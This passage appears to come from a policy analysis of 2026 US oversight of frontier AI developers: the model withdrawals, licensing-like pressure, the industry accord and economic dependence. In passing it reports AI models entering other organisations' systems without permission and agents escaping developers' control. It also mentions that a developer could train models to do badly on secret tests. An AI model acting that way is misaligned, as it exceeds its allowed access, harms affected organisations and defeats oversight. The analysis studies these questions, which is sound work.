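The order gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. Agencies would develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Training compute, revenue and number of users are not criteria. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, though officials may share their assessments.

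Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, choose with officials which "trusted partners" would use it first, and give the government access for up to 30 days before the release to those partners. If a developer planned to give partners access on 1 October and the public access two weeks later, officials could have the model from 1 September, about six weeks before the public.

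Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

Technology leaders had already influenced the order's text. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and others. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30, a change that a small company would probably not have won.

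### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, at about 1 p.m., the White House phoned the company and demanded that it disable both within roughly an hour and a half, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A formal directive from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The directive used export rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The directive covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching off both models for everybody, so the export restriction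 also ended access for US citizens.

The legal basis looks weak. Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence uses, which the essay calls an odd choice. It is also debatable whether a company exports anything when it lets customers use a model that stays on its own computers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

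Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic later tested one of the reported demonstrations on several models, and all of them could reproduce it.

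Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But the officials have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it either, even though the US government was among the groups that together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards.

The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the talks as intense and daily. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He lifted the remaining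 controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. DW reported that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter, with the government's help, to block the reported technique. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with access by foreign nationals, the formal subject of the directive.

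This was far harsher than anything in the state laws. If the withdrawn models had earned $10 million a day, Anthropic would have lost $190 million in revenue over the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July, or 190 times the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

The government acted even though, by Anthropic's account, the models had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the harm to those customers was limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and competitors sold similar ones. A regulator would have much more reason to hesitate before acting against an irreplaceable bank.

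### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

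Officials made a request of OpenAI but issued an order to Anthropic. Critics of the administration attribute the difference to its earlier quarrel with Anthropic, but timing may also explain it. Officials could delay GPT-5.6 without taking it away from anyone, while Fable 5 already had customers. Hostility to Anthropic also cannot explain why officials restrained OpenAI.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and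 whether a developer that joins can still share its model with foreign governments.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn what officials worry about. This does not explain why the public cannot know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can object. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

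### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

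The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in detail in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
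|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and use, and keep it from hacking outside systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Independently assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
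| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers resemble a large bank's internal checks, but a bank also has government examiners, and none of the accord's layers includes one. The company hires its own auditor, who has no deadline for finishing the work. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met the deadline for hiring an auditor. The promise about the board is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

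The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding but thought the December meeting added "heft" to it. The accord's dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company announces it. State law could also make some promises enforceable, because California's SB 53 would require a company to follow the accord's controls if it wrote them into its published risk framework.

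The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, not an AI regulator. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first step was to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law.

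In June, officials withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, as far as Anthropic knew, had harmed nobody. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The government is not known to have ordered any model off the market because of these incidents, and the difference from June is hard to explain.

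Export rules may suit a fear of foreign misuse better than they suit a laboratory accident. The government may also have found it harder to act against three leading developers at once than against one, just as bank regulators find it harder to act when many banks are weak. Or officials may have disliked the disruption in June. The public record does not show which of these reasons mattered.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

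The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. The label lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems and contracts. Congress mainly meant it for products that an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

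The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, unlike a designation by FSOC, did not bring the company a supervisor, safety standards or tests. It punished Anthropic by cutting it off from business, and did nothing to make its models safer for anyone who still used them.

The courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still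 stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer can influence its models and needs that ability to fix dangerous faults.

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because it had another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. If only one company had been able to do the work, the threat would have been much less credible.

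The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger, either. In June it let agencies and selected companies use Mythos 5, and Trump signed the accord with Anthropic's chief executive four days after the appeals court upheld the designation.

### Heavier or lighter, episode by episode

The table scores each episode against the treatment that a less important AI company would get.

| Episode | Written rules | Supervision | Enforcement | Protection from failure |
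|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No new duties | Heavier for covered models, if the developer agrees | None | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Heavier: a licence requirement, then conditions | Heavier: daily talks and continuing reports | Much heavier: withdrawal | None |
| GPT-5.6 | None | Heavier: officials knew the first users and approved the wider launch | No formal action, but a delay | None |
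| Unpublished framework | Unknown | Probably heavier | Unknown | None |
| September accord | Promises, not duties | Slightly heavier, mostly by the companies themselves | None | None |
| Pentagon designation | No safety standards | None added | Much heavier: lost business | Weaker, because the company has fewer customers |

None of the episodes protected a developer from failure, so they don't support the idea that the government was already propping up these companies. They do show leniency in regulation, since large developers helped to weaken the June order and in September received a voluntary accord instead of binding rules.

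Enforcement varied most. Anthropic faced the two harshest measures and also signed the accord, although its systemic importance hardly changed between February and September. Importance drew officials' attention to the developers but does not explain what officials then did.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote both the October Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system, in which officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps work together because the treatment of Fable 5 was an implicit threat to any developer that refused a request. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after its rival lost two models.

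The administration's opponents are not the only ones making this argument. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval regime.

The government maintains that developers take part by choice. Section 3(c) of the order and Trump's remarks about self-policing support this position. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models. Lutnick weakened this position when he announced the return of Fable 5, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

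Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were literally subject to a licence requirement from 12 June until Commerce relaxed it. GPT-5.6 needed no licence, but OpenAI waited twelve days for officials to approve its wider launch, which kept the model from the public much as a licensing law would have. These cases support Conner's description of what happened that summer.

They are weaker evidence of a lasting system. Developers have released more models since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved them, tested them without the power to block them, or only heard about them in advance. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the arrangement as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. That phrase may be more accurate than "licensing", which suggests that every applicant faces the same test.

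An essay in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped him. A private request is much harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to it has no order to contest in court. Officials may therefore have more freedom if they avoid the word "licence" than they would under a licensing law.

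Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some of the bills now before Congress would create such a process.

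### Confidential pressure in banking and AI

Bank supervision is also largely secret and leaves a lot to officials' judgment. Examiners do not publish their ratings, and a private letter is often enough to make a bank change its behaviour. Regulators have also made very important requests informally, as when the Federal Reserve helped organise new bank loans to Mexico in 1982.

But Congress gave bank supervisors their powers and specified what those powers are for. Examiners also collect evidence continually, so they can compare a bank with its own record and with other banks. The officials who withdrew Fable 5 had to judge a reported jailbreak within days of the model's release, using a law written for exports.

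Defenders of the informal approach can point to its speed. On 12 June the directive came less than five hours after the White House's phone call, while a new agency might have spent weeks collecting comments. But regulators can also act quickly under existing law. California's bank supervisor used its statutory powers to close Silicon Valley Bank the day after the run on it.

Banks and AI developers differ most in what they can do when they think officials are wrong. A 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to let banks appeal important examination findings to officials who did not make them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court, though a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. A developer may also be reluctant to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its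 next release, and a bank can have the same worry about its examiners.

MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had departed from its own published guidance. A developer that objects to a decision under the AI framework cannot make that argument in public, because the government has not published the framework.

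## How economic dependence on AI could soften its oversight

Developers may avoid suing officials whose goodwill they need, and officials may avoid confronting a developer that the economy or their own agency relies on. In the forbearance model, such reliance raises C, the cost of acting now, so an official might wait when she would otherwise act.

The chance that a government would rescue an AI developer is weak evidence of how willing its officials are to write or enforce safety rules. A government could relax those rules to keep a developer profitable even if it would never bail the company out. It could also rescue a developer and then regulate it more strictly, as governments did with banks after 2008.

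### From reliance to hesitation

Suppose delaying a new model by three months would prevent $10 billion of harm on average and cost the developer $2 billion in revenue. An official weighing only those figures would order the delay, but she may also expect the order to frighten investors. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* put the value of the eight largest American technology companies at $22 trillion in March 2026, so a 5% fall in their shares would reduce their value by $1.1 trillion.

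Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that a $1 trillion loss in share values could reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). At that ratio, the 5% fall would cut spending by $38.5 billion. The delay would then cost about four times as much as the harm it prevents, so the official waits.

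Reliance could affect her decision through at least four channels.

| Channel | Why an official might hesitate | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and share prices | Voters might blame her government for a crash or recession | Officials cite growth or markets when they weaken a safety rule |
| Debt | Losses might spread to banks, insurers and pension funds | A finance ministry asks for leniency, or indebted developers get milder treatment for the same fault |
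| Few suppliers | Agencies and businesses might lose a service they cannot replace | Widely used models get exemptions or longer deadlines |
| Lobbying | Developers warn her of these dangers and may exaggerate them | A rule changes after developers make an economic argument |

### Growth and share prices

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, came close to making the economic argument openly in late 2025, when he wrote on social media that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites a share of over 90% for the first half of 2025. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists treat imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, only $40 million adds to American output.

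According to Basil, a Reuters reporter, the three co-chief investment officers of the hedge fund Bridgewater told clients on 27 July 2026 that regulation could destabilise AI investment by lowering returns or making the future harder to predict. They thought higher interest rates and falling share prices were less likely to reduce companies' desire to spend. But they also wrote that regulation has a crucial role in preventing harm. Two months later, one of them, Greg Jensen, suggested that regulators supervise the largest holders of computing power more closely.

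Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed raised his question about "too big to fail" the following week. According to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*, he thought the industry might have grown large enough for policymakers to discuss its effect on the whole economy, and he wanted to compare the boom with earlier ones. *Beyond Valuations*, by researchers at his bank, argues that the financial risks of AI investment go beyond overpriced shares and may include long-term structural changes.

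Bridgewater's note is an argument about how regulation might affect investment, and Schmid's question is about financial stability. Neither is evidence that an official relaxed a safety rule, and Schmid has no authority over such rules.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with stricter AI safety duties than the state has now. He noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his stated objection was that the bill judged models by their cost and size and ignored how people used them. A year later, when the industry was even bigger, he signed SB 53. The industry's importance may have helped make that law milder than SB 1047, but it did not prevent it.

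A fall in share prices alarmed officials in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week before partly recovering. If the whole loss had lasted, Myers West's ratio implies that consumer spending would have been $140 billion lower. Yet on 3 December the White House task force kept up the pressure, though very mildly, by agreeing on dates for parts of the September accord.

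### Debt spread through lenders

The largest cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of revenue, but they now also borrow heavily. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips.

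The Bank of England estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are guarantees to separate companies that borrow to build data centres, so outsiders struggle to tell who would bear a loss.

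A safety order against an AI developer could cause losses for its suppliers and their lenders. Myers West lists OpenAI contracts for $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and about $22 billion from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. If officials kept OpenAI's next model off the market for a year, OpenAI would have less money to pay these suppliers, which might then have trouble paying their own lenders. Pension savers could lose money too. The state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a fund that helped finance a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

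New York passed the RAISE Act anyway. The governor had it softened first, but no public evidence appears to connect her changes with the pension plan. Federal officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, despite the company's huge commitments. That delay lasted less than two weeks, so it is weak evidence of what officials would do if a restriction might bankrupt the company.

Britain's finance minister wrote a letter on behalf of HSBC, but no comparable letter about an AI developer appears to have become public. In its warning about borrowing, the Bank of England did not call for lighter safety rules. The Bank also sees advanced AI as a threat to financial firms' cybersecurity, which gives it a reason to want strict safeguards.

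Some critics allege that regulators have been too lenient about finance. In a draft resolution for the House of Representatives, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, accuses federal regulators of avoiding robust scrutiny of AI companies' debt and circular deals. Scherer, in *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, claims that regulators are taking steps that could inflate the bubble further. Myers West gives the example of a Labor Department proposal to open workers' retirement accounts to private equity and private credit. The proposal would loosen a protection for savers and might bring data-centre builders more money, but it would not change what a developer has to do before releasing a model.

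### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Bank of England warned that financial firms increasingly share the same technologies and providers. This overlap could make officials reluctant to withdraw a widely used model, even if its developer has no debt.

The gradual return of Mythos 5 may be an example of this leniency, because Commerce let selected companies and agencies use the model again before other customers. Officials may have made the exception because those users needed the model. They may also have trusted those users more, since officials could check who was on the list.

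The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that having substitutes matters more than reliance itself, since OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic. Doing without several suppliers at once would have been harder, which may help explain why the government is not known to have withdrawn any models after three developers reported incidents. The incident case fits the dependence theory better than most, but officials have not given dependence as their reason.

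Leicht doubts that a government can need AI without also needing OpenAI. If the company failed, its customers, suppliers and investors would suffer, and other developers might lose their funding as confidence fell. This argument is reasonable for bankruptcy but applies less to a safety order against one model, which leaves the developer's other products on sale.

### Developers who stress their own importance

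In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for AI investment. She withdrew the remark after an outcry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, distanced himself from it, and Sacks ruled out a bailout.

Leicht argued a few weeks later that OpenAI had more to gain from seeming too big to fail than from an actual rescue. That impression reassures investors and gives politicians a reason to keep helping an unpopular industry through policies such as permits for data centres and favourable copyright rules. A president who withdrew that help would risk a stock market crash and trouble with foreign governments that have made deals with OpenAI.

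But developers can overplay this argument. After Friar mentioned a backstop, critics treated unrelated OpenAI proposals as bailout requests, including one to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to more of the AI supply chain. The administration had also publicly ruled out a rescue, so investors could no longer quietly assume one. Leicht thought OpenAI had a weak political claim to a rescue in any case. American carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 partly because they employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections. OpenAI employs far fewer people, mostly in California, where elections are not closely contested.

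Later events support his prediction of a backlash. On 29 October 2026 Casar introduced his resolution with Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, and eleven other Democrats, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution rejects giving failing AI companies either money or "exceptional regulatory support." In November Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that Democrats expect the industry's precarious finances to be a popular subject with voters.

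Leicht worried mainly about losing subsidies and permits, though, and he gives no example of a backlash that led to a stricter safety rule. A simpler explanation for the tougher bills of late 2026 is that AI agents had escaped their developers' control several times that summer.

Lobbying has weakened at least one measure, President Trump's June 2026 order on early access to models. But the technology leaders who objected to an earlier version mostly feared losing the race with China. A government that needs American developers for that race depends on them more for strategic reasons than for growth or jobs.

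### Federal attempts to override state laws

Attempts to override state AI laws are a more plausible case of softening, because they would remove duties that developers already have or will soon have. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025. On 11 December, a few weeks after Sacks warned of a recession, Trump tried another method, an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

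The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify laws that were too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks was to help draft a federal law to replace them. The order's introduction credited the administration's earlier deregulation with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment.

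An executive order cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53 came into force a few weeks after the order, and Illinois went on to pass its own frontier-model law in 2026. The order could still have discouraged other states from introducing similar bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

Sacks's post and the order's introduction are good evidence that officials had investment in mind, but much weaker evidence that they would have left the states alone if the economy had relied less on AI. Trump already favoured deregulation, having revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The new order also cited the cost of following 50 sets of rules and the administration's objection, unrelated to economic dependence, that some state laws force ideological bias into models.

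Officials' personal financial interests could also explain lighter oversight. Casar's resolution states that David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, had investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he was pushing to remove obstacles for the industry. Sacks has denied having a conflict of interest. If his investments did influence him, they would have done so even if AI were a small part of the economy.

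The timing also makes growing dependence an unlikely main cause. Four of the largest technology companies spent 71% more on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Myers West. If reliance were driving policy, the pressure to override state laws should have increased. Instead, each successive federal bill overrode less state law, and the administration restrained three models in June. Reliance may have kept policy milder than it would otherwise have been, but that can't be observed directly.

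### Settling the terms before a crash

Ramzanali wants Congress to plan for a crash now, because frightened lawmakers tend to pass whatever is quickest and shelve larger reforms. He opposes bailouts, but if the government does help companies, he wants the public to get something in return, such as shares in them. The Casar resolution also opposes bailouts, including emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, debt guarantees and injections of capital, and it would leave insolvent AI companies to ordinary bankruptcy. But a resolution of this kind only expresses the House's opinion, so a later Congress could ignore it.

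A ban on bailouts might make safety regulators more lenient. If the Treasury can lend to a struggling developer, officials can withdraw a dangerous model and still limit the damage to the developer's lenders. Without that option, waiving a safety rule may be the only help they can offer, and it requires no money from Congress. The Open Markets report, drawing on work by legal scholar Cheryl Block, classes relief from legal obligations as a covert form of bailout. Casar's phrase about regulatory support might cover such a waiver, but the tools his resolution names are all financial. Congress could close this gap by forbidding regulators to waive safety duties because a developer is short of money.

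Ramzanali also proposes ways to make the government less dependent on a few companies. He would separate the businesses that develop AI models from those that own data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash* explains that the same few companies often own or invest in both, which encourages them to build too much. If officials then restricted the model of a data-centre owner's main customer, the owner could rent its chips to another developer, though it could still be hurt if that customer didn't pay its bills. Ramzanali would also turn data centres abandoned in a crash into a public cloud, which might give government agencies another place to run models.

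The Open Markets report argues that the industry does not deserve special protection, because AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy and a crash would not spread as a banking crisis does. The argument about contagion has some merit, since AI companies have no depositors who can start a run, and Leicht notes that other businesses could reuse much of their equipment. But the Bank of England's findings about interconnected lending make that argument less reassuring. The claim that AI lacks strategic importance is harder to accept after June 2026, when officials considered two models dangerous enough to take off the market. Officials who think AI is that powerful will probably keep worrying about losing access to it, and having more suppliers would reduce that worry more than a promise not to pay for bailouts.
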